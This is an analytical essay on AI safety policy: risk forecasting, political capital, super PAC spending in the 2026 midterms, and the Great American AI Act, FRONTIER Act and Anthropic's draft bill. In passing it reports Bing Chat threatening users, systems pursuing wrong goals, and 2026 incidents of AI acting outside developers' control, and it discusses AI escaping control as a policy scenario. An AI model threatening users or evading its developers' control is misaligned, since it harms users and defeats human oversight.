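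In one thought experiment, two forecasters both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. Under one common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better, and under another, about a trillion. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers enormously for a whole career and still have an excellent record. The first rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report higher probabilities.

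Errors of this size matter because the harm is so large. If licensing in the example were worth about 5,500 units in the escape state instead of 40, it would overtake resilience funding at a probability of about 1% instead of 61%. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the extinction risk below 1%, which would favor resilience funding, while the median AI expert put it above 1%, which would favor licensing. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward should decide how a person lives.

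The law professor Matthew Tokson replied to them in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), arguing that extinction by AI lacks precedents only if one treats it as a single event. Forecasters can break it into parts that do have precedents. AI already beats people at chess and many other tasks, existing systems sometimes pursue the wrong goal, and people have driven many less capable species to extinction. Forecasters can then estimate the probability of each part and multiply the results.

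This gives the estimates some basis but doesn't make them precise enough for cost-benefit analysis. If each of three parts could reasonably have a probability from 10% to 50%, their product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 12.5%. In the version of the example where licensing becomes the better choice at 1%, that range includes probabilities above and below 1%, so either choice could still be better.

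### Helpful if the risk is negligible, adequate if it is high

Narayanan and Kapoor proposed instead that a policy should help on balance even if the risk is negligible. T and R both pass this test, but L fails because it does so much damage if AI is controllable.

The test's only definite condition guards against overreaction, so a government can pass by taking only a small step against a deadly technology, though it would fail for restricting a harmless one. The reader who objected to the essay pointed out that uncertainty also applies to the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably make extinction more likely.

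Requiring a policy to help if the risk is high as well, as that reader suggested, is still a weak condition, since T meets it with 5 units out of a possible 40. A stricter condition would require a policy to be *adequate*, say by achieving at least half as much as the best available measure in each case. That would be 3 units if AI is controllable and 20 if it may escape. R meets the first requirement and L meets the second, but nothing on the list meets both.

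An RDM analyst would respond by revising the list. Suppose a new bill funds resilience now and starts licensing only if specified warning signs appear, and that it is worth 5 units if AI is controllable and 25 if it may escape control. The bill meets both requirements. It isn't strictly no-regret, because it has regrets of 1 and 15, but it has the highest expected value for anyone who puts the chance that AI may escape control between about 5% and 79%. The hard part is choosing warning signs that would appear early enough.

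Narayanan and Kapoor treat the two mistakes differently because they believe a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Anyone who wants restrictions therefore has to justify the risk estimates behind them. Tokson objects that this principle would invalidate a large share of existing law. Even if one accepts the principle, it is mainly an argument against licensing today, and a much weaker one against a bill whose restrictions begin only after evidence of danger has appeared.

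Requiring strong evidence before adopting a policy can also prevent that evidence from being gathered. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, note that Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023 and that Microsoft never published a report explaining why. They distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how developers do it, such as reporting requirements, and argue that ignorance is a reason to adopt the second kind. Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency, so this argument strengthens the case for T but doesn't settle whether T is enough.

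### Planning for the worst case

Tokson would go further than transparency. According to him, scholars of regulation widely accept that precaution may be justified when a new technology carries an uncertain but nontrivial risk of catastrophe. In that situation a government should follow maximin, choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. Tokson applies this to AI because, he says, most experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, but his argument requires only that the risk be nontrivial.

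SB 1047, a California bill, would have imposed basic safety requirements on the developers of the most capable models. Tokson called it a small step in the right direction. The larger program is much stricter. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel summarizes an article written with Tokson and Albert Lin that recommends licensing and government review before release. These measures are close to L, as one would expect from applying maximin to overall outcomes.

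One reply is that precaution also has catastrophic downsides. Winter and Bullock warn that strict rules could drive AI development to countries with less oversight and delay solutions to serious problems. If a loss of control could then happen abroad, licensing at home has the same worst case as doing nothing, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. A defender could exclude that scenario as too far-fetched, but that requires judging how likely it is, and maximin was supposed to make such judgments unnecessary.

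The legal scholar Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general because it is likely to reduce well-being. He makes exceptions, including one for worst cases that are very bad and not improbable, but in that case an ordinary cost-benefit analysis may recommend the same precautions. Maximin is easiest to defend when a government gives up little by following it. The two camps disagree about whether that is true of AI, since one of them expects large gains in medicine and living standards. Tokson himself allows that regulation might be unjustified if the uncertain benefits it blocks outweigh the uncertain harms. This is sensible, but it reintroduces cost-benefit analysis.

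### Which futures and alternatives to include

Robustness is usually easier to achieve than strict no-regret, because a robust policy only has to be good enough, not the best. The water agency found a plan that kept costs acceptable in 175 of 200 futures. To be strictly no-regret, the plan would have had to do at least as well as every alternative in all 200.

But a policy can look robust because an analyst left something out. In 2007, before Congress renewed a program in which the federal government covered insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that, without the program, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND varied that assumption along with 16 others. At almost any other level of compensation,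 the two agencies would have concluded that renewal would save taxpayers money, because taxpayers would have paid for the uninsured losses anyway.

An AI analyst could make the same mistake by leaving out the futures in which licensing sends developers abroad, or in which a model escapes control before anyone has agreed on the warning signs. Whether a policy counts as robust also depends on the alternatives it is compared with. If "adequate" means at least half of the best available result, R is inadequate in the escape state while licensing is possible, because it achieves 4 units out of 40. If lawmakers decide that licensing could never pass, the best available result falls to 5, and R becomes robust although it still achieves 4 units.

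## Political capital: whether a small bill uses up support

A legislature may have time for two AI bills and still pass only one, because the first used up the support that the second needed. For example, advocates might call in all their favors for a transparency law and have none left when they ask for strict licensing. But people use "political capital" to mean at least four resources, and only some of them are used up this way.

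| Resource | What a campaign for a bill takes | What could restore it |
|---|---|---|
| A sponsor's favors | Votes from colleagues, who expect something in return | Helping colleagues with their own bills |
| A movement's credibility | Nothing, unless its warnings look wrong or exaggerated | Warnings that turn out to be right |
| Advocates' working hours | Meetings, drafting, phone calls | Hiring |
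| Donors' money | Advertising, lobbying, election spending | New donations |

Advocates have limited working hours, so one who spends a day on a whistleblower bill can't spend that day on an audit bill. But a movement that gives ten accurate warnings ends up with more credibility than it started with.

Inaccurate warnings use up credibility. The AI policy specialist Anton Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, describes a "boy-who-cried-wolf" effect after 2022. Advocates often used the example of AI-assisted bioweapons to make the danger vivid. They usually hedged, but some officials came away more alarmed than the evidence justified. When early studies suggested that the models of the time posed only a limited biological risk, officials trusted those advocates less. Because this loss of trust came from the argument for regulation rather than the size of any bill, a small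 bill backed by an exaggerated case could do as much damage as a large one.

### Two models of political capital

Political scientists have studied political capital mainly through US presidents, whose wins and losses in Congress are easy to count. In one model, capital is a stock that each fight depletes. This model draws on Richard Neustadt's *Presidential Power* (1960), which argued that presidents cannot command Congress and have to persuade it. Public prestige and a good reputation among other politicians make persuasion easier, so a president should be careful with both. (Neustadt also thought that politicians judge a president by past results, so his account leaves room for winning to build capital up.)

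Rivers and Rose (1984), in *Passing the president's program*, estimated how much public prestige helps a president pass proposals through Congress. Earlier studies had compared presidents' popularity with their success rates, which is misleading if popular presidents attempt more. For example, a popular president who passes ten of twenty proposals has a lower success rate than an unpopular one who passes four of five easy proposals, despite passing more than twice as many. Rivers and Rose modeled presidents as choosing how much prestige to use. They estimated that, for a program of the same size, a 1% increase in public support raises the rate at which Congress approves a president's proposals by about 1%.

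Collier and Sullivan, by contrast, concluded in 1995 that a president's approval rating made no difference to the president's ability to change members' positions on votes. Even if Rivers and Rose are right about the effect of public support, they didn't measure how much of it is left after a fight, so their result doesn't show that fights use it up.

In the rival model, winning restores political capital. Cohen argues in *Presidential Leadership in Public Opinion* that voters judge a president's strength partly by how the president fares in Congress, because the news covers those contests heavily. One chapter, *Success in Congress and Perceptions of Presidential Strength* (2015), tests whether presidents who win more votes in Congress look stronger to the public. Cohen also compares success in Congress with approval ratings and with the incumbent party's share of the presidential vote from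 1956 to 2008. That period has only 14 elections, so the comparison with vote share provides only limited evidence.

It is also hard to tell cause from effect, since popularity may help presidents pass legislation, which may in turn make them more popular. *Promise and Performance* (1985) studied the causes and uses of public support in a single model to address this, and found that more popular presidents had more influence over legislation.

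Both models may exaggerate how much depends on a president's choices. According to *Presidential-Congressional Relations in an Era of Polarized Parties and a 60-Vote Senate* (Bond, Fleisher and Cohen, 2014), a president's success depends most on which party controls Congress. A run of victories may only show that the president's party won a lot of seats.

A commentary in The Hill's *Whole Hog Politics* argues that political capital works somewhat like a bank account, but only in Washington, where presidents have the most leverage when they take office and then lose it. Results matter more with the public. Ronald Reagan attacked inflation and stagnation early, the economy recovered in time for him to win 49 states in 1984, and he then had political support to use on the Cold War.

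AI safety laws are poorly suited to earning political capital this way. Leicht points out that they impose paperwork and reporting duties first, while the benefit is that a future disaster doesn't happen. A legislator who passes one can claim a victory but can't show voters that it has improved their lives.

### When a campaign pays for itself

The two models can share one formula. Suppose a campaign uses c units of capital whatever happens, a win returns w units, a loss takes away a further l units, and the bill passes with probability q. The expected change in capital is:

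q × w − (1 − q) × l − c

A campaign uses c units of political capital, gains w if the bill passes and loses a further l if it fails. In the depletion model, w is zero, so every campaign leaves its supporters with less capital. In the replenishing model, w is larger than c, and a campaign adds to its supporters' capital on average if q, the bill's chance of passing, is greater than (c + l) / (w + l). With invented values of 2 for c, 5 for w and 6 for l, q must be greater than 8/11, or about 73%.

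| Campaign | Chance of passing | Expected change in capital |
|---|---|---|
| Small bill, weak opposition | 90% | +1.9 |
| Small bill, strong opposition | 50% | −2.5 |
| Large bill, strong opposition | 20% | −5.8 |

So even if winning restores political capital, a small bill still uses it up when opponents fight hard enough. Recent history gives some evidence of how hard they fight small AI bills.

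### The opposition to SB 1047

The California legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Leicht wrote soon afterwards that the campaign had left a "galvanized opposition". The bill's vocal critics included both academics who favored open-source AI and companies other than the established AI firms. Most kept opposing it even after its supporters made substantial concessions. Leicht expected them to be more effective next time, since they now knew each other and knew which attacks to use.

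If opponents fight a bill just as hard after concessions weaken it, advocates who start with a small bill may not face less opposition.

Supporters of the attempt reply that the opposition would have formed anyway. Technology companies employ lobbyists all year, and a bill takes months to become law, so the companies would have noticed any serious AI bill in time to fight it. Staying quiet would also have done harm, because people would have wondered why advocates who feared a catastrophe had proposed nothing to prevent it.

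Later events suggest that SB 1047 did not exhaust its sponsor's political capital. State Senator Scott Wiener got a transparency law passed in 2025, and in November 2026 he won election to Congress with help from a pro-regulation funding group, as NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports. But the 2025 law was narrower than SB 1047, as one would expect if the opposition had reduced what could pass.

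### The association with the Biden administration

Advocates may also have lost Republican support by working with a Democratic president. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was one of their main achievements, and Leicht argued that they had failed to protect it from partisan attack. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he was not there to talk about AI safety.

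The association with Biden was probably not the only cause. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, uses Vance's remark as an example of how sharply political interest rises and falls, and suggests several explanations, including changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition over AI. American partisanship also doesn't explain very well why the summit series that Britain started in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit had become the AI *Action* Summit by the time of the Paris event.

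Republicans did not turn against the subject for good, either. By 2026 a Republican was co-sponsoring the Great American AI Act, which included federal versions of the strongest state laws on frontier AI. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay from mid-2026, counts 40 members of Congress who had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), up from only a handful in early 2023. It counts only about three who would push for safety even if it hurt them, so the growth has been mostly in talk. But that growth came in the same years that advocates were supposedly running out of political capital.

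### Super PACs and New York's 12th district

A super PAC is a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Two super PAC networks fought over AI regulation in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. Its donors included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wanted stronger safeguards and had significant backing from Anthropic.

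By September, Leading the Future had raised $125 million and Public First $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic did not allow its money to be spent on elections. NDTV Profit puts final spending at more than $63 million for Public First and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker's lower total of $79 million for AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats.

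The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's frontier transparency law, and was running in the Democratic primary for the 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, used federal records to calculate a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, about 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

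Co-writing a small transparency bill, now law, was enough to make Bores the industry's first major target. That may have used up much of his political capital, but Lasher had been the favorite from the start, so Bores might have lost anyway. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the district will still have a representative who has taken up the issue, and the movement may not have lost much.

Leading the Future gained surprisingly little from defeating Bores. NDTV Profit reports that his defeat mobilized AI safety advocates. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, and the group's only named Democratic donor said he wouldn't give again. This doesn't fit the replenishing model, in which a victory attracts support.

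The networks' overall records are less informative. Voters elected 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates and 10 of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. According to Sledge, only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Choosing easy contests can produce a good record, which is the same problem Rivers and Rose found with presidents' success rates.

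### Leicht's argument about concentrated spending

Leicht argues in the essay *The Flood* (summer 2026) that money can damage the cause it is supposed to help. Only a few organizations can spend AI safety money on politics, so opponents can easily identify them, raise money against them and attack any candidate they support. Opponents can cancel the effect of this spending with a much smaller sum. Each race that attracts the money becomes a race about AI. Candidates see this and avoid the subject, and congressional leaders encourage members not to take a position.

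Leicht recommends spreading the money across many groups with different politics, so that a conservative focused on national security and a left-wing populist could each find a version of AI safety to support. Opponents would then have no single faction to run against.

The case for concentration is that a divided movement might never win anything. Political operatives also told Leicht that Public First had little choice but to get involved in New York. If it had stayed out, Leading the Future might have gained a reputation for ending the careers of candidates it disliked, as the crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, did in 2024. Leicht replies that once voters care about AI, the popularity of a position will matter more than the money behind it.

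Some of this has happened. Leading the Future's spending provoked a response, including a new super PAC, Guardrails Alliance. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Guardrails Alliance launched in June specifically to counter industry groups. It spent more than $1 million against each of two candidates, and both lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

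The claim that money scares candidates off the subject has held up less well. By November, dozens of Democrats had won on anti-tech platforms, and Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mentioned human extinction in connection with AI on election night. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he then backed state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed. Leicht may still be right about rules for the most capable models, since much of the campaign was about data centers, jobs and children's safety.

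### How scarce advocates are

Working time is advocates' scarcest resource. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* repeats an estimate that US AI governance has roughly 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The estimate comes from a 2025 count of job titles on organizations' websites and LinkedIn, which found the equivalent of about 203 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates.

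The number of advocates is better evidence of a shortage than the ratio, because a movement with a thousand advocates might reasonably employ three thousand researchers. Fifty-six people would each have to cover almost ten members of Congress, without counting state legislatures. The essay's author runs a think tank that does this kind of work and admits to having a stake in the argument, and hiring since 2025 may have changed the numbers. The shortage extends to Europe, where senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 of them with industry and 12 with civil society.

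Time spent on a small bill may also help a larger one. The essay cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations moved people's attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, a barely noticeable shift. It concludes that persuading a policymaker takes many conversations, preferably with different people. A meeting about a transparency bill could be the first of these and make a later meeting about audits easier.

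Advocating a small measure prepares people for a stronger one only if the advocate explains the danger. The essay describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten organizations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on AI. The submission named no specific risk, because the organizations worried that officials who disagreed about a risk would dismiss all of it. Time spent on such submissions may help a small measure pass but does little to prepare anyone for a stronger one.

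### Whether a small bill displaces a larger one

The best argument against using political capital on small bills is that opponents seem to fight them about as hard as large ones. SB 1047's critics didn't relent after concessions, and Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against the co-author of a transparency law. In the earlier invented example, transparency was worth 5 units and licensing 40 if AI may escape control. If both campaigns used the same amount of capital, someone sure of that danger should choose transparency only if it were more than eight times as likely to pass. If transparency had a 90% chance of passing, licensing would be the better choice if its chance were above 11.25%.

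Licensing may have even less chance in Congress. A federal bill has to pass both houses, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a veto, so a determined opponent can stop it at several points. If no larger bill could pass, the small bill displaces nothing in the short run, however much political capital it uses.

Public opinion also reduces the political capital that small bills use up. In the NBC exit poll on Election Day, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear being on the wrong side of voters more than they feared pro-AI spending. A legislator with that fear loses little by voting for a transparency law and may gain from it. This evidence is weaker for bills on catastrophic risk, which poll respondents rank somewhat below nearer-term AI concerns.

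For most supporters, endorsing a bill takes a signature and perhaps an afternoon. The burden falls mainly on the lead sponsor and the few groups that draft and defend the bill. Endorsements can still affect a bill's image. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA's support for SB 1047 made it easier for critics to portray the bill as an attempt to slow AI adoption.

Some small measures may even build political capital. Leicht argues that government AI safety institutes met much less resistance than regulation did and gained expertise and broad respect, so their advice should carry weight when governments are ready to do more. Leicht thinks advocates should have concentrated on the institutes instead of using up political capital on early regulation. This supports choosing small measures that few people oppose, but a transparency law is not always one of them.

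The displacement claim is fairly convincing for advocates' hours and for sponsors who become targets. It is much less convincing for public support, which grew during these fights. If a failed campaign also uses up more political capital than a successful one, as seems likely after SB 1047, advocates have another reason to prefer a small bill, provided it will probably pass.

### Evidence that would separate the two models

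State legislatures would be a better place to test the models than the presidency, because they consider many AI bills and some of these pass or fail by a few votes. Researchers could compare sponsors of bills that narrowly passed with sponsors of bills that narrowly failed, and compare both groups with similar legislators who sponsored no AI bill. They would measure how many co-sponsors each legislator attracted for their next bill of similar difficulty.

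If fighting for a bill uses up political capital, sponsors who narrowly won and sponsors who narrowly lost should both do worse than legislators who stayed out. If winning restores it, the narrow winners should do better than the narrow losers and at least as well as those who stayed out. If neither group differs from those who stayed out, party control and public mood probably matter more than a sponsor's political capital.

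Lobbying disclosures could show whether stricter bills draw more opposition. Researchers would count the organizations that registered against each bill and, where states require disclosure of spending, add up what they spent. Surveys of legislative staff before and after a campaign could show whether they came to trust advocates' warnings less. Advocacy groups could also record how many hours their staff work on each bill and what other work they put off to do it.

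## Legislative windows and the concessions made to use them

Even a bill with plenty of support needs a legislative window, which the political scientist John Kingdon called a "policy window." His *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on 247 interviews about health and transportation policy in Washington, describes three processes that mostly run separately. Officials come to see a condition as a problem the government should solve, often after a disaster. Specialists work out proposals, sometimes years before anybody asks for one. Politics shifts, through an election or a change in the public mood. A window opens when a problem, a proposal and favorable politics coincide.

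Windows close when the news moves on, important people change jobs, or legislators pass something and feel they have dealt with the subject. People who have waited years for one are therefore tempted to accept concessions they would refuse at any other time.

Kingdon also argued that success in one area can spill over into the next. Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, then trucking and railroads in 1980. Politicians saw from the first victory that deregulation could benefit them politically, and reformers could reuse their coalition and arguments. If AI policy works the same way, a transparency law would make an audit law easier to pass. But Kingdon also described legislators who pass something and lose interest, so his theory alone is not enough to predict whether a small first law would help or hurt later ones.

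### Eleven bills and no floor vote

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the latest change in Washington's mood to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cybersecurity and cyberattack. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws, and the announcement helped persuade Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Supporters now had a problem to point to, a sponsor from each party, and a proposal that borrowed from existing state laws.

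On June 4 they released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. To become law, it needed floor time, when the full House or Senate debates and votes. The majority party's leaders control most of that time. A Congress ends every second January, and any bill that hasn't passed both chambers by then has to start again.

The draft covered subjects from school curricula to cybersecurity, so as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes how the sponsors split it into 11 bills, each for the committee responsible for its subject. The Science Committee approved the bills it received in July. By September 17 none had reached the House floor, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow." The rules for the most capable models were in a separate bill before the Energy and Commerce Committee.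 Obernolte hoped for a hearing on that bill in November and a vote on a recombined package in December.

Disagreement about the measures doesn't fully explain the delay. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told the same conference that the large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits. Yet he had not seen a serious AI bill reach the floor. The day before, he and 106 other Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. Johnson had said in June that the House would act once it could build consensus around a package, according to The Center Square's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*.

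Scarce floor time pushes small measures into large bills. A whistleblower bill that few people oppose may never get its own vote, so its supporters look for a larger bill to attach it to. Its passage then depends on what else is in that bill.

### What the June draft offered

The Great American AI Act would have applied its main safety rules to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* describes what those companies would have had to do:

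- They would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage.
- They would hire an auditor, licensed by CAISI, to check twice a year whether they were following the rules and whether their plan was adequate.
- They would report serious safety incidents within 15 days and imminent dangers within 24 hours.

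Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft would also have put CAISI into law and funded it.

In exchange, states would have been unable for three years to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. They could still have regulated how people use AI and enforced laws that apply to everyone, such as civil rights laws. CAISI's authority would also have ended after three years, so Congress would have had to renegotiate both halves of the deal at about the same time.

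Each sponsor had given something up. Obernolte had supported a 2025 attempt to block state AI laws without putting much in their place, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. Trahan, who had favored more oversight of AI, accepted broad preemption. It was unclear how much Trahan had conceded. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the bill would not override the Illinois law.

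### Why Bullock judged it net-negative

Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but "net-negative" as written. The praise was for the framework itself, and the criticism was of the concessions made in exchange for it.

The federal half was better than the state laws it resembled, mainly because it let a federal agency write detailed rules. California's law requires developers to publish a safety framework but gives the state no realistic way to demand a good one, and Elon Musk's company xAI complies with a cursory document. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could have set a minimum standard. Illinois requires audits, but developers pick and pay their auditors, who may compete to be the most lenient. A federal agency could have licensed auditors and revoked the licenses of bad ones.

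Even this half had gaps. Bullock couldn't find a clear penalty for a developer that hired an auditor, handed over its records and then ignored the auditor's advice. The whistleblower section would have protected only employees who reported violations of federal law, leaving out anyone who reported a serious danger that broke no law. State laws already covered much of what the section did protect.

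The larger problem was preemption. No earlier federal law had used the words "specifically regulating," so courts would have had to decide what they meant. Bullock expected them to look at a state law's effect rather than its stated subject. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because federal law already barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses. California argued that it was regulating sales, but the Court found that the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, a state law about chatbots used by children might be preempted if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models.

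Bullock thought losing existing laws mattered less than losing the ones states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. As AI becomes more capable, states may enact rules that were politically impossible in 2026. Congress has found it much harder than states to pass AI laws, so the country could end up with a 2026 framework for a much more dangerous technology.

This part of the argument depends on a forecast about state politics, and the record is mixed. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 over the industry's objections. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a frontier transparency bill that cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable," according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). If federal pressure can stop some state laws anyway, less is lost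 when federal preemption blocks them. But Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in a primary and plans to bring the bill back.

Bullock did not recommend abandoning the federal bill. Bullock argued that the trade would be "a very reasonable compromise" if the bill preempted only the state laws it replaced, and that most of the AI safety community would then support it or stay neutral.

### The groups that fought it

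Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, ran ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, the former congressman Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake." He argued that the draft would turn the minimum that states now require into a maximum, and that states had been protecting people from technology companies for two decades while Congress did little.

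Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control and supported its provision for auditors, but thought a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the draft's wording in court to get state laws struck down. Fiefia, who signed the letter, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

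Much of the opposition had little to do with catastrophic risk. Teachers' and flight attendants' unions called the draft a giveaway to the AI industry, and consumer groups objected to losing state protections. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter." Leicht argues that this breadth was a deliberate choice. Safety groups had joined a very wide alliance to defeat the 2025 attempt to block state laws, and most of its members would never accept preemption in exchange for rules that addressed only frontier AI. This made it hard for the alliance, which was good at stopping bills, to support one.

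According to Leicht, the groups had also bet that Congress would have to offer better terms as more states passed laws and more voters cared about AI. They wanted to defeat a premature deal quickly because it could get in the way of a better one. Leicht considered this strategy reasonable but thought it had significant downsides. It may have scared off co-sponsors and taught other politicians that they will face a hostile ad if they propose an unusual compromise on AI safety.

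### The case for taking the deal seriously

Leicht liked the draft and wanted safety groups to give it more attention, though he thought it would probably never pass. Trahan told reporters in June that "something needs to happen this year," according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026).

The case for urgency grew stronger on June 12, when the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock took no position on whether the decision was wise, but objected that the government had improvised it from powers designed for other purposes and given the company no due process. Without a new law, officials would keep handling dangerous models this way.

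If Congress rejected the draft and did nothing, states could go on passing laws, but the executive branch could also go on regulating case by case. People could therefore disagree about the draft for reasons that don't depend on whether AI may escape human control. Someone who expected the executive branch to intervene erratically had a reason to accept a flawed statute, while someone who trusted state legislatures more had a reason to hold out.

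### How the terms changed after June

The sponsors had released the draft to gather criticism, and they used some of it. The later versions gave up different state powers in exchange for different federal ones.

| Version | State rules it would override | What it would require or allow |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June | Laws specifically regulating AI development, for three years | Published safety plans, licensed auditors, incident reports within 15 days |
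| FRONTIER Act, July | New duties for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Published safety plans, licensed auditors for the largest developers, incident reports within 72 hours, emergency orders suspending a model |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, and state orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Evaluators without licenses, court orders blocking a model |
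| Trahan's rewrite, November | Only laws less protective than the federal one | The FRONTIER Act's rules, wider incident reporting, and audits of AI that helps build new AI |

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, seven weeks after the draft. Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes its central addition, a power for the Commerce Secretary to suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only after a new finding of danger. The developer could challenge the order, and the government would have to justify it.

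Preemption now covered three subjects instead of AI development in general, which was close to the compromise Bullock had proposed. The advocacy group Public Knowledge came to support the bill, a shift Representative Lori Trahan credited to the narrower preemption. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill the most promising proposal yet for governing frontier AI. He particularly liked that auditors' standards could change as the technology did.

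ARI was less satisfied. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it welcomed some of the revisions but objected that the bill would preempt the state laws immediately, while the market for federal auditors would take years to build. The revisions also removed the three-year limit on preemption. The new terms were better for child safety and consumer laws, but possibly worse for someone who wanted California to be able to write stricter frontier rules in 2030.

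Co-sponsor Scott Peters warned in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that "the window to get AI policy right is closing." But political momentum over the following months favored stronger rules. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes incidents that summer in which AI systems acted outside their developers' control, and public warnings from employees. Hashim thought stronger state laws were imminent and that a new federal bill should go further than the FRONTIER Act.

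Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on October 16, was weaker in important ways. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and the court would have to consider how blocking it might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not also require the court to consider the harm from not blocking the model. Evaluators would register with Commerce but would not need a license (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Commerce could not set stricter standards later, so with many state laws gone, anyone who wanted stronger rules would have to get another bill through Congress.

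Hashim credited the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment. Bullock called it "pretty reasonable," though weaker, and said a safety-minded person might limit emergency powers if they didn't trust the executive branch to use them fairly. Anthropic had recently faced that danger. But the draft was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's request in June, reported by Reuters in the Miami Herald, that Congress not block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law.

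Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company would revise the preemption language. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cimino's defense in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't also limit regulation somewhere. If he is right, those members will want preemption in exchange for their votes, and a bill without it may not pass.

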